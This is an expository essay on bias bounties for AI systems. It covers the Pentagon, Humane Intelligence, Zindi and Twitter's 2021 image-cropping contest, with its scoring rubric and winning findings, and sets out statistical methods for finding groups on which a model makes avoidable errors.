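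As evidence, he recorded the model choosing the same three people out of five ten times in a row. He put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 0.06%, but if every choice of three were equally likely, it would be about one in a billion. Such a low probability rules out only random choice, because a model that always picked the three most experienced candidates would also give the same answer ten times. Better evidence for bias comes from another part of his method, in which he held most of the prompt constant and changed one thing at a time. If swapping a man's name for a woman's changes who gets selected, experience can't be the explanation.

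Hoodlet was less happy with the handling of his reports. The organisers had no agreed classification of findings to score against. They rejected some of his early reports because the model had hedged with words such as "might" or "likely", as when it described women as likely to be caretakers at home. Others passed the reproduction check but then failed because the client did not see any bias, with no further explanation. When he asked the organisers to correct the priority of about a dozen findings, they reclassified the findings as not applicable. Hoodlet is an interested party, but he won, so losing doesn't explain his criticism. He also says the organisers were receptive when he raised these problems afterwards.

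Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported that the department had announced two bounties, and its chief AI officer said the results could powerfully affect policy. Kucenko and colleagues found no information about the second bounty. The department later worked with Humane Intelligence on an exercise that tested three language models for use in military medicine. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the exercise had uncovered hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, including demographic biases, but that officials would say little more about them. The department can still act on such results, but military patients and other hospitals don't learn what the problems were.

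### Bugcrowd's private service

Bugcrowd, a partner in the Defense Department's contest, began selling bias assessments in 2024. The customer decides the scope, length and reward scale with Bugcrowd's guidance. Bugcrowd then picks researchers it trusts, based on their skill at writing prompts, to look for bias in the customer's language model. It checks their findings, ranks them on its own severity scale and pays more for more serious bias.

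A company that fears bad publicity may be willing to buy a private assessment even if it would never hold a public contest. The researchers may also get better access than the public has. But people outside the company can't tell whether a private assessment found nothing, found a great deal, or never took place.

### Humane Intelligence's four sets of challenges

Humane Intelligence has held more bias bounties than anyone else. It announced the first of ten planned programmes in 2024, with money from Google.org, and had completed four sets of challenges by the end of 2025.

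The first set was about language models that produce false, biased or misleading text. Beginners looked for gaps in a collection of prompts and wrote new prompts that drew harmful answers. Intermediate entrants generated synthetic data to fill the gaps, and advanced entrants built a model to predict which prompts would draw harmful answers. Prizes ranged from $800 to $1,500.

In the second set, held with the counterterrorism company Revontulet, participants built a classifier to separate extremist propaganda from other images without labelled examples. Advanced entrants also altered images to make their own models misclassify them. The third set, held with the Indian Forest Service, was about where to plant trees. Some participants wrote essays on fairness, and others worked out which features of the land matter or built a system to recommend sites.

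The fourth set ran from 6 October to 14 November 2025 and was about making video-conferencing platforms work better for neurodivergent people. It had a design track and a machine-learning track. According to Zoom's *Humane Intelligence* page, the company gave a small cash grant to support the winners. This was a friendly gesture, but much less than inviting outsiders to test Zoom's own models and report what they find.

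Searching an existing model for groups with high error was not the main task in any of the four sets. Participants in the prompt-writing contests looked for bad output, whoever it might affect. The accessibility challenge was about a group chosen in advance, and much of the other work was ordinary model-building on a socially useful subject. This probably has to do with access, since a nonprofit can define a challenge without a company's permission but can't hand out a company's model and test data.

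### The move to Zindi

Humane Intelligence closed its last self-hosted bounty in November 2025 and said it would move the programme to Zindi, a data science platform with users in more than 185 countries. It expected standardised screening and scoring to lower its costs, and it hoped to attract more people without advanced degrees.

Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* followed, a $10,000 contest scheduled for 28 August to 31 October 2026. Participants had to measure where Overture Maps, an open map dataset, is missing roads, buildings and important facilities in the United States, and whether the gaps are worse in places vulnerable to fires, heat and drought. They were therefore looking for communities badly served by a dataset rather than by a model's predictions.

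The scoring is odd for a bias bounty. Zindi ranks entries by root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error across areas) against gap scores that the organisers have already calculated. Every entrant also receives a scorecard comparing rural with urban areas and tribal with non-tribal land, but it doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose there are 1,000 areas, and an entry is off by 10 points in each of 20 tribal areas and by 2 points in each of the others. Its root mean squared error is 2.43. Halving the error in the tribal areas would reduce this to 2.10. Cutting the error in the other areas by a quarter, from 2 points to 1.5, would reduce it to 2.05 and earn a higher rank. A participant who wants to win may therefore do better by working on the other areas, even though squaring gives the large errors in tribal areas more weight than a plain average would. Only a separate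 $500 prize rewards finding an important pattern that the automatic scorecard misses.

The new rules also require the top three participants to assign Zindi the worldwide copyright in their winning code, whereas Bias Buccaneers let participants keep all rights to their entries.

### Who wins

Most of these contests were open to the public, but Kucenko and colleagues found that the winners mainly had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. Even in the Defense Department's contest, which required no code, the winner was a security professional who ran controlled tests and filmed the results. The pool of winners also seems small. According to Humane Intelligence's published lists, six people or teams won prizes in more than one of its four sets, and one person won in three.

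A list of winners doesn't show who entered, and a contest to build a classifier will favor people who can build classifiers. When the third set included an essay track, its seven winners included people with backgrounds in ecology and economics. For chatbots, there is direct evidence that ordinary users can do well. Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* reports that a single intuitive question could trigger the same biased response as an advanced technical one.

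That helps much less when participants must submit both a rule that defines a group and a model that does better on that group. Kucenko and colleagues favour separate categories with different requirements, and training for people with no coding experience. An organiser could also split the prize, paying one person for identifying a group and another for improving the model's performance on it.

### What participants risk

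Taking part can also be unpleasant or dangerous. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops at a 2022 computer science conference on how bias bounties could serve queer people better. Nine teams of about three to five people either revised an existing scheme for judging harms or devised a new one. Six of the teams discussed the risks of taking part in bounties or using AI systems. Someone who reports how a system treated them may have to reveal that they are gay or transgender, and one team worried about forced outing. Participants may also have to get a system to produce a lot of abuse aimed at people like themselves, read it, and send it to the company responsible.

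The teams suggested allowing anonymous reports, removing personal details, warning participants about disturbing content, and providing a "digital toolkit" that explains the risks of sharing data. These measures are sensible and mostly cheap, but anonymity is hard to combine with prize money. Zindi, for example, asks top winners for proof of identity, proof of residence and a letter from their bank. A trusted third party could collect the payment and pass it on. One team proposed putting local youth centres in charge of young people's data.

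Automatic testing reduces the need for personal testimony, because the organiser can check a claim against data without knowing who made it. But testing how a model treats gay people requires a dataset that records who is gay, which carries a similar risk of disclosure for everyone in it.

The complaint about unpaid work is harder to answer. In a contest with a few prizes, most people who do useful work get nothing, and the organiser keeps the benefit. Even the winner may not be especially well paid. Hoodlet's $9,000 comes to $60 for each of the 150 findings he submitted. The Defense Department's $250 payments are a modest improvement because they reward people who finish below the top three. Paying people from affected groups a fixed fee, with a bonus for accepted findings, would go further.

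### Who is in control

Dennler and colleagues argue that these repairs are not enough. A company that runs its own bounty chooses the system, the definition of harm and the judges. It is unlikely to offer a prize for showing that the system shouldn't exist, although one workshop team said this is often the right answer. Others pointed out that queer users are a minority, so a scheme that measures severity by the number of people affected will tend to rank harms to them low. Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot be an effective auditing process unless the affected communities own them. Some participants imagined a version in which communities could veto a system altogether.

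Only two of the workshop's nine teams discussed ownership and incentives, while six discussed the risks of participation. All the participants could attend an academic conference, spoke English and had enough technical knowledge to examine AI systems, and the number who were queer was not recorded. The workshop is therefore good evidence that informed people think of these problems, but weak evidence of what queer people in general would want. The argument about control mostly holds without the workshop, because a conflict of interest is real however many people mention it. But "cannot be effective" is too strong, because a company can fix a model's errors on a group for selfish reasons and still leave the group's members better off.

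Kucenko and colleagues are more cautious about designing bounties together with affected people, which they think companies might see as an extra burden. They therefore propose case studies to find out where the interests of companies and affected people can be reconciled. They also say that participants' involvement should be more than token, and recognise that making bounties more attractive to companies can make them worse for participants. For example, a company might respond to a flood of weak reports by demanding technical credentials, or protect its secrets with a non-disclosure agreement.

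A community organisation can set its own scope and publish what it likes, but unless the company cooperates, it can usually study only the model's inputs and outputs. A law requiring companies to give qualified outsiders access would ease this trade-off between independence and access. Without such a law, a company could supply the model and data but agree in advance to let an outside body choose the judges and publish all accepted findings after a fixed delay.

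### Why so few companies have tried it

In November 2021 the research firm Forrester predicted that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022, according to RetailWire's *Companies place ‘bias bounties’ on AI algorithms* (2021). Kucenko and colleagues found none in their survey, where the only bounty from 2022 was the face-labelling contest, which a nonprofit ran. The British government and the US standards agency NIST have both recommended bias bounties, but neither recommendation is binding.

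The survey lists reasons companies may hesitate to run a bounty. Announcing one may look like an admission of bias, and journalists may report the findings but ignore the effort to uncover them. A serious finding might require the company to collect a new dataset or withdraw the product. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible algorithms, adds that the people harmed by biased algorithms are often not paying customers, and that regulators rarely force the issue. A security breach, by contrast, costs the company money directly.

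Legal risk can be an argument for or against running a bias bounty. Peter Cassat, a law firm partner quoted in Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?*, said that systemic discrimination can lead to legal claims, so any method that reduces it has value. One of the workshop teams thought legal risk was a reason for companies not to look. A bounty probably reduces the risk if the company can repair its model quickly, say within a month. Otherwise, it may produce evidence that the company knew about the problem and carried on.

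Companies that make AI products often pay for other kinds of reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the policies of 264 such companies up to August 2025. About 40% ran a security bounty, but only 18% of the companies mentioned AI problems in their policies. Ten policies accepted reports of harmful or insecure output, and 12 ruled them out. Some companies that revised their policies in 2024 set specific rewards for issues such as bias. A search for bias bounties could easily miss such a reward inside a general security programme. The November 2024 finding that only Twitter had held a bias bounty on its own AI tool is therefore safer as a statement about dedicated contests than about every payment for a report of bias.

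Five companies said they excluded AI problems because these could not be reproduced reliably, and two said they could not patch them. These objections are fair for a single strange answer from a chatbot, but much weaker for a report that shows a high error rate on a defined group and includes a model that does better. The certificates of Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore meet both objections for models that predict something with a known answer. However, most of the companies' policies concern chatbots and similar products, whose output often can't be checked against a known answer.

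GPTZero now pays outsiders to test its own detector. Besides its prizes for single false positives, it offers $1,000 a month for a research finding, such as a benchmark of the detector. Evidence about groups could qualify, though GPTZero doesn't specifically ask for it. Humane Intelligence and Digital Green have been planning two challenges on FarmerChat, Digital Green's AI assistant for small farmers in Africa and India. The challenges are meant to draw on the knowledge of women farmers, but no dates had been set when Humane Intelligence described the plan.

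## Having people judge written reports, as Twitter did in 2021

Twitter's bias bounty asked people to look for bias in a model that cropped pictures. Nobody had a list of correct crops, so no program could count the model's mistakes. Participants wrote reports, and a panel scored them. The contest took place almost a year after users began complaining about the model. By then, Twitter had already stopped using it for many pictures.

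### How the model chose a crop

From January 2018, Twitter used the model to crop the pictures its users posted, so that previews would fit different screens. The model predicted saliency, which is how much people tend to look at each part of a picture. Twitter had trained it on eye-tracking data, which record where volunteers look in an image. Such volunteers are often college students, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*.

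*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how the software crops a picture. The model scores each point on a grid laid over the picture. If the scores on the left and right nearly match, the software crops to the middle. Otherwise, it finds the highest-scoring point and trims the width or height, trying to keep that point inside the frame. It repeats this for every shape of preview.

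Only the highest score counts, however narrow its lead. Suppose two people stand at opposite ends of a wide photo, and the top score is 0.51 on one face and 0.49 on the other. If only one of them fits in the crop, every preview will show the first person. Yee and colleagues call this argmax bias, after the mathematical term for the option with the highest value. It matters more when thousands of users share the same photo, because they all see the same crop.

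### The complaints of 2020

On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, tweeted that Twitter's cropping favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users tested their own pictures that weekend. In the best-known test, they posted an image containing both Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, and the preview showed McConnell.

One user pointed out that single examples like these could not establish a systematic bias. Another ran a fairer test with 92 comparisons of faces from a research dataset, all on a plain white background, and found that the model tended to pick Black faces over white ones. Twitter said its preliminary tests had detected no discrimination, according to the German broadcaster DW. Users also complained that some crops showed a woman's body but not her head.

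### Twitter's internal audit

Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, collected pictures of celebrities whose gender and ethnicity were recorded in Wikidata, a public database. They sorted the pictures into four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. To compare two groups, they drew one picture at random from each, joined the pictures side by side and noted which one contained the most salient point. They did this 10,000 times for each of the six pairs of groups. Their standard was demographic parity, which here requires the model to pick both groups about equally often.

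The model picked women more often than men and, by a smaller margin, white people more often than Black people. When the choice was between a white woman and a Black man, it picked the woman 63.5% of the time, give or take one percentage point.

The researchers then scored each picture separately and compared the highest scores. The preference for women remained, but the preference for white men over Black men reversed. A face's score therefore depended partly on what was next to it. Most of the pictures had dark backgrounds, and the researchers suspected that lighter skin stood out against them. This would also explain why the user who tested faces on white backgrounds got the opposite result. The researchers called this explanation speculative and said it would not excuse the disparity.

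The audit found much less evidence for the complaint about women's bodies. In samples of 100 pictures of each gender, at most 3 crops missed the head, usually because the most salient point was something like a number on a sports jersey. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane found a much higher rate in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, which started from the pictures that users had complained about, red-carpet photos taken in front of walls covered in logos. They gathered 336 full-length photos of women at similar events, and 138 of the crops (41%) focused on the body. The rate ranged from 19% to 79% between albums.

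Both results can be right, because a random sample of celebrity pictures may include few with logos in the background. The model often cropped such pictures badly, and users' complaints showed this better than the low average in Twitter's random sample.

Yee and colleagues recommended replacing the model with something that gave users more control. In May 2021 Twitter began showing standard-sized photos uncropped in everyone's timeline on mobile phones. It still used the model elsewhere, and a spokesperson called its removal "a work in progress".

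### The contest

Twitter (2021) opened the contest on 30 July and closed it on 6 August. It shared the model and the cropping code and asked participants to find harms that its own audit had missed. Each entry had to describe a harm, explain why it mattered, and include the code and data needed to reproduce the result. Participants also graded their own entries using the rubric. First place paid $3,500, second place $1,000, and third place $500. The most innovative and most generalizable entries won $1,000 each.

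The four judges were a research scientist at OpenAI, the founder of a nonprofit that teaches cryptography, the principal scientist of a law firm specialising in AI, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's own head of security. Zatko had a conflict of interest, but the other three came from outside the company. All four also advised on the rubric.

### The scoring rubric

Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team behind the contest, said writing the rubric was the hardest part, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led first-ever bug bounty AI bias* (2021). Researchers had classified algorithmic harms in many ways, but she found very little work that broke them into separate items and put a value on each.

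According to Kucenko and colleagues, an entry first earned base points for the types of harm it showed. Harms from ordinary pictures earned more than harms that someone could cause on purpose by doctoring a picture. Within each category, denigration, stereotyping and under-representation earned more than reputational, psychological or economic harm.

The judges then applied multipliers for the severity of the harm, the number of users affected, the strength of the justification and method, and how clearly the entry demonstrated the risk. They applied another for the likelihood of the harm or, if the harm was deliberate, for how easily someone could cause it. Creativity could also raise the score.

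*The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő's entry from Cambridge University, includes a self-assessment that shows some of the weights. Verő claimed 20 points for stereotyping, 20 for under-representation, 15 for erasure and 8 for reputational harm, for a base score of 63. The multipliers were 1.2 for damage, 1.3 for affecting all users, 1.3 for a harm that probably happened daily, 1.0 for justification and 1.5 for clarity. Verő multiplied the base score by the sum of these, 6.3, to get 396.9 points before any bonus for creativity.

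The same formula can show how much a group's size matters. Suppose one participant shows that the model crops out people with facial scars, and another shows that it crops out people who wear glasses. Both claim stereotyping and under-representation, with equally good evidence. Suppose the multiplier for a small group is 1.0.

| | People with facial scars | People with glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Base points | 40 | 40 |
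| Damage | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Affected users | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Likelihood | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Justification | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum of multipliers | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Score | 240 | 252 |

The report about glasses scores 12 points, or 5%, higher. The gap could be wider in practice, since a harm to a small group usually happens less often. If the multiplier for likelihood also fell to 1.0, the report about scars would score 228.

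Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League told Tech Brew that this multiplier would discourage people from looking for bias against small groups, such as trans people, who can suffer some of the worst harms. The multiplier does favor reports about larger groups, but group size makes much less difference here than it does to μΔ, which shrinks in proportion to the group.

Costanza-Chock praised the extra points for analyses that covered more than one marginalised community, which could offset some of the disadvantage.

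The types of harm made a bigger difference. If the participant who wrote about scars had also claimed 8 points for reputational harm, the score would have risen from 240 to 288, well above the report about glasses. Participants therefore had a reason to list every harm they could argue for, and the judges had to consider each claim, though they could reject weak ones. Verő claimed four types of harm from one set of crops, and under-representation alone would have scored 126.

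### The winning entries

Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize. He used an AI face generator to produce realistic faces, altered their features and checked which changes raised the saliency score. The internal audit had compared photos of different people, which also differed in pose and background. Kulynych compared versions of the same face, so differences in pose and background matter less, as long as the generator did not change the lighting or expression along with the feature being tested.

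According to ZDNet's *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms*, making the skin lighter, or warmer, more saturated and higher in contrast, raised the score in 37% of cases. Making the features more stereotypically feminine raised it in a quarter of cases, making the face younger in 18%, and making it slimmer in another 18%.

These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. The 37% combines several changes to the skin, so it doesn't show how often lightening alone raised the score. To judge the preference for youth, one would also need to know how often making a face older raised the score.

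Kulynych acknowledged that a week had not left enough time for rigour. But he told The Next Web that if bounties accept early evidence, harmful software will not stay in use for years while researchers collect proof (*Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic*, 2021). This is a good reason to pay for preliminary findings, as long as the organiser then pays someone to check them.

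The company HALT AI came second. It found that in pictures of several people, the model almost never picked someone with white hair as the most salient, according to ZDNet's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues*. The model also sometimes cropped out people in wheelchairs. Twitter's engineers mentioned "spatial gaze biases" in their announcement, reproduced in *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People* (Leow, 2021). People in wheelchairs may have been cropped out because their faces are lower in the picture than those of people standing nearby. Neither the announcement nor The Next Web's report states how often this happened.

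Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, won third prize. She tested memes with text in two languages and found that the model favoured Latin script over Arabic. Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer, won the prize for innovation by showing that the model favoured emoji with lighter skin.

The prize for the most generalizable entry went to an anonymous participant who changed the model's choice by adding nearly invisible pixels to a picture. Someone could use this trick to control who gets cropped out, which makes it an example of deliberate harm.

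### Cheap rooms and expensive soap

Verő's entry did not win a prize, but it is an unusually well-documented test of a group that the internal audit could not have examined. Verő used photos from Dollar Street, a project that documents homes around the world and records each household's income. For each of 31 subjects, such as floors or toothbrushes, Verő compared photos from the poorest quarter of households with photos from the richest quarter, joining them in random pairs as the internal audit had done.

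Verő expected the model to favour the richer households, but the result depended on the subject. The model tended to pick pictures of the poorer household's ceilings, floors and walls, and of the richer household's detergent, shoes and books. Verő suggested that it favoured clutter in pictures of rooms, and logos, shiny surfaces and full shelves in pictures of objects. Averaging over all the subjects would have hidden much of this difference, because the two tendencies partly cancel out.

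The harm done by cropping a photo to someone's floor is less clear. Verő argued that showing poor people's clutter and rich people's possessions could reinforce stereotypes about both groups. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only the crops, not what viewers concluded from them.

### What the audit's categories missed

The audit could not have revealed most of these findings, because its four groups were defined only by race and gender. The researchers could have added age, and perhaps disability, if they had thought of them. But no list of demographic categories for photos of celebrities would have led them to test Arabic text or emoji. Participants in the contest also studied the effects on veterans and religious groups. Collier (2021) reports in *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* that the model had learned to ignore people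 wearing headscarves.

Verő's entry also shows an advantage of human judges. They could consider income labels from outside Twitter, which the automatic scheme of Globus-Harris and colleagues cannot use.

### Why a crop has no accuracy score

None of the prize-winning findings is a group error, because there is no correct crop to compare the model's choice with. Yee and colleagues write that there is no "ideal" solution when two people can't both fit in the frame.

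Eye-tracking data could supply labels, with a crop counted as correct if it kept the part of the picture that people looked at first. But if viewers look first at young, slim faces, a model that crops to those faces would be rated perfectly accurate and its bias would not count as error, which was also the problem with Amazon's hiring records.

The audit needed no labels because it measured how often the model picked each group. But when only one of two people fits in the frame, picking one more often means picking the other less often, so no model can raise both selection rates. A better model can, however, reduce avoidable errors for one group without increasing them for the other.

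Equal selection rates would not settle whether the cropping is fair either. Yee and colleagues point out that being the person in the crop means something different in a photo of software engineers than in one of criminals. Showing the whole photo helps both people in it because nobody has to choose between them. Participants could not have proposed this solution if they had been required to submit a better model.

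The red-carpet photos are an exception. Almost everyone would agree that a preview of a person should include the head, so mistakes can be counted. Prabhu and colleagues ran the same 336 photos through Apple's saliency model, placed the crops by Twitter's rule, and found none that focused on the body. The photos and Apple's model are therefore close to a certificate of sub-optimality, with an improvement of 41 percentage points.

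The researchers warned against concluding that Apple's model is better in general, and a certificate wouldn't require it to be.

### The work of judging

The organisers had about four weeks to write the rubric, agree terms that let people from any country take part, and get approval from Twitter's legal, security and marketing staff. The code was already public, which made concerns about trade secrets easier to address.

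When the product lead, Jutta Williams, went to bed on the last evening for entries, the team had received eight. By morning it had 32. The staff had less than 48 hours to read, analyse and grade them before passing them to the judges. Even without sleeping, a person who read them all would have had less than an hour and a half for each.

That is very little time to check an experiment, and self-grading saves time only if the graders can trust it. To reproduce Verő's results, for example, the staff would have needed the photos and income labels, which Dollar Street had shared on condition that Verő not pass them on. Verő suggested asking Dollar Street for them, but also claimed a multiplier of 1.5 for clarity on the grounds that anyone could reproduce the work.

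The judges disagreed, and some staff strongly favoured entries that weren't going to win, so they added honourable mentions for entries with important findings but low scores. This was a sensible correction, but it suggests that the rubric left out something they cared about.

Disputes would be harder to settle in a larger programme. An organiser needs a procedure for duplicate reports and for claims it disputes, according to Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination*. The organiser should also tell participants what it can change and by when. The Algorithmic Justice League argues that organisations need "digestive systems" to assess reports and act on them.

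Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme but acknowledged that this would take a lot of investment. Twitter never held another.

### The critics and the organisers

Critics of the contest objected to the scoring, the choice of model, the access and the pay. Twitter did not publish the winning entries' scores, which the Algorithmic Justice League called a missed opportunity for transparency, according to Kucenko and colleagues. This criticism is hard to answer, because publishing five scores would have taken almost no effort. Without them, nobody outside Twitter can tell whether the multiplier for affected users changed who won. The League also wanted clearer definitions and a better justification for the weights.

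Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch objected that Twitter had opened up a relatively unimportant algorithm while keeping those behind its timeline and targeted advertising closed. The Algorithmic Justice League agreed that the company was taking little risk, since users had already exposed the problem and Twitter had published an audit and partly retired the model.

A low-risk model is a reasonable choice for a first attempt, and the company still faced headlines about its racist algorithm. But the contest is weak evidence that a company would expose a model its revenue depends on.

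Twitter told ZDNet that it had run the contest to bring researchers together, reward them and learn about the kinds of harm such a model can cause, not to find further changes to make to its product. By that standard the contest did fairly well. Twitter concluded in *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* that it couldn't solve these problems alone. Participants came from around the world, and some had no expertise in machine learning.

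In Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, Chowdhury said that companies often respond only to the loudest complaints about bias, because many of the people affected have no contacts there. An open contest gives more of them a way to report bias, though Twitter's still required code.

The organisers also concluded that the biases seemed to come from the model's training data, and hoped that others who used the same public eye-tracking datasets would benefit. That explanation is plausible, but participants mostly tested how the model handled new pictures rather than examining the training data. The internal audit had not examined whether the eye-tracking data contributed to the disparities either.

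Kucenko and colleagues classify the contest as open box, but they also describe an article by Lopez arguing that participants got no meaningful view of the model's inner workings. Participants could submit pictures and get back saliency maps, scores and crops. That was enough to demonstrate a harm, as the winners did, but not to explain it. Lopez also argued that the contest let Twitter claim to be transparent and strengthen its position in the debate about bias.

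Kulynych told ZDNet that a company might use bias bounties to legitimise a system that is harmful by design, since looking for bias assumes that the system should exist. Twitter's rubric covered harms more broadly, though, and the company had already decided to move away from automatic cropping. The worry applies more to systems such as face recognition, which could be equally accurate for everyone and still invade their privacy.

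The organisers' decisions on pay are the hardest to defend. Chowdhury had criticised companies for benefiting from people who find problems in their systems without rewarding them, yet about 25 participants in her contest went unpaid. Split equally among the 32 entries, the $7,000 would have come to about $219 each. The contest also offered no reward or recognition to the users who had raised the problem in 2020.

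## Searching for groups with avoidable error

In an automatically tested bounty, participants must submit both a group and a model that does better on it than the current model. They usually have labelled training data and can run the current model on it, so they can easily see its mistakes, but deciding which groups to try takes more thought.

### Scanning one column at a time

The simplest way to search tabular data is one column at a time. The participant first splits the labelled rows into a training set and a test set, and divides the values in numeric columns, such as age, into bands. For each value or band in a column, they train a new model on the matching training rows and check whether it makes fewer mistakes than the current model on the matching test rows.

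Suppose a participant does this for the income model, using weekly working hours and a test part of 10,000 people.

| Hours a week | People | Current error | New model's error | Mistakes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 1,000 | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| 20–34 | 1,500 | 14% | 10% | 60 |
| 35–44 | 5,500 | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| 45 or more | 2,000 | 26% | 25% | 20 |

A participant who tried only the value with the highest error would prevent 20 mistakes. The group working 20–34 hours is the better find, even though its current error is below the overall 17.5%. High error is a useful hint about where to start, but training a small model on a table is so quick that it makes sense to try every value.

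Both stages are harder for small groups, because the new model has few rows to learn from and the participant has few to test it on. One dataset that Globus-Harris and colleagues used covers the incomes of 21,918 people in Oregon, of whom 311 were Black. They kept a fifth of each dataset for checking submissions, so about 62 of these people would be in that portion. If a model's true error rate on this group is 20%, its measured error on a sample of 62 could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

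### Combining columns

The next step is to scan pairs of features. Twenty yes-or-no features give 40 groups with one condition and 760 with two, because each of the 190 pairs of features has four combinations of answers.

| Conditions | Groups | Average members among 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 760 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 9,120 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 77,520 | 625 |

Scanning single columns first and then subdividing only the groups with high error would save time, but it can miss a serious problem. Suppose a model has the following error rates, with 1,000 people in each of the four combinations of race and sex.

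| | Men | Women | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| White | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Black and white | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The model looks perfectly fair by race and by sex, yet it is wrong nine times as often about Black men as about Black women. Checking each pair of attributes would find this problem, but a model can also look fair on every pair and show a problem only when three attributes are combined.

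Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu named this problem in the title of their 2018 paper *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. That paper gave a method for meeting certain fairness requirements on a huge, even infinite, collection of overlapping groups, according to Tosh and Hsu's *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021). The method assumes access to a program that can solve classification problems in which some mistakes are penalized more heavily than others.

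Tosh and Hsu's results suggest that having many groups on the list is less of a problem than having small ones. They prove that a learning method can meet Rothblum and Yona's standard of serving every listed group nearly as well as the best available model for that group. Their bound on the shortfall grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. However, halving the bound for one group requires data on four times as many of its members.

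Adding a condition never makes a group larger, so once a group is too small to test, a participant can skip all its subdivisions. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes a tool for debugging image models that drops any group with fewer than ten images. With this shortcut and some other optimizations, the tool searched combinations of four attributes about 510 times faster than a program that checked every combination. A participant can't skip a group's subdivisions just because the group has low error, as the Black men in the example show.

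### A classifier that can defer

Globus-Harris and colleagues describe two ways for a program to search for the group and the model together. The first trains a classifier that can answer 0, 1 or "defer". The proposed group is everyone for whom it answers 0 or 1, and those answers are the proposed model's predictions. For everyone else, the classifier defers, which leaves the current model's prediction in place.

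Training minimises a loss. Correcting a wrong prediction lowers the loss by 1, and spoiling a correct one raises it by 1. Deferring, or giving the same answer as the current model, leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the current model predicts a high income (1) only for employees with a degree, and the data contain five people.

| Person | Self-employed | Degree | True label | Current model | New classifier | Cost |
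|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | No | Yes | 1 | 1 | Defer | 0 |

The first three people have identical features, so the classifier must give them all the same answer. Answering 1 corrects two predictions and makes one correct prediction wrong, for a total of −1. Answering 0 or deferring would give a total of 0, so 1 is the best choice. No classifier that uses only these two features can bring the total for all five people below −1.

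The proposed group consists of persons 1 to 4, so its weight μ is 0.8. The current model is wrong about two of the four and the new one about one, so the improvement Δ is 0.25 and μΔ is 0.2. The average cost over all five people is −0.2. The two figures always match in this way, because each −1 removes one mistake from the data and each +1 adds one:

average cost = −μΔ

A classifier with the lowest possible cost therefore gives the pair (g, h) with the highest μΔ that this type of classifier can express.

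The costs do not determine whether person 4 belongs in the group. If the classifier deferred on this person, μ would fall to 0.6 and Δ would rise to one third, leaving μΔ at 0.2. The search can therefore include people for whom nothing changes in a badly served group. This does not affect a score based on μΔ, but a participant who wants to show the organiser who is badly served should remove them.

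The true labels of new people are unknown, so the program has to estimate the costs from their features. Globus-Harris and colleagues did this with two decision trees, each applying up to seven tests in a row. One tree predicts the cost of answering 0 and the other the cost of answering 1. The classifier gives the answer with the lower predicted cost, or defers if both predicted costs are above 0. In the example, the predicted cost of answering 1 for a self-employed person with a degree would be −1/3, the average of −1, −1 and +1.

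### The test on 13 states

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried this method on 2016 census data from 13 states, with income as the label. After each round, they updated the model and searched again. The search generally stopped after two to five rounds because it found no further improvement.

They then measured the final models' errors on 11 demographic groups (six racial categories, two sexes and three age bands). For comparison, they introduced the same 11 groups one by one and trained a separate decision tree on the members of each. Across all 143 pairs of a state and a group, the automatic search's error rate averaged 1.8 percentage points higher than the comparison's. Its average error rate was lower for five groups: women, young people, and Black, Native and "some other race" respondents.

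This is a good result for the automatic search, because the other method had the advantage of training on the groups that the test measured. But an average over 143 pairs can hide a state where the search did much worse on one group, just as overall error can hide a group's high error. Stopping early also doesn't show that the models were close to optimal. In a later trial with students, teams that combined algorithms with their own analysis did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone.

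The groups were also hard to describe. Each consisted of whoever two seven-question decision trees selected, so the organiser learned little about who had been getting bad predictions. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest running the automatic search first and then introducing the demographic groups, which should reduce error further.

### Alternating between the group and the model

The second method needs only ordinary yes-or-no classifiers. It starts with any group and any model and improves them in turn. When the group is fixed, it trains a model to make as few mistakes as possible on the group's members.

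When the proposed model is fixed, the program looks for the best group to use it on. Only people on whom the current and proposed models disagree matter, because the choice of model makes no difference for anyone else. The program labels these people 1 if the proposed model is right and 0 if the current model is. It then trains a classifier to predict this label from their features. The people for whom the classifier predicts 1 become the new group.

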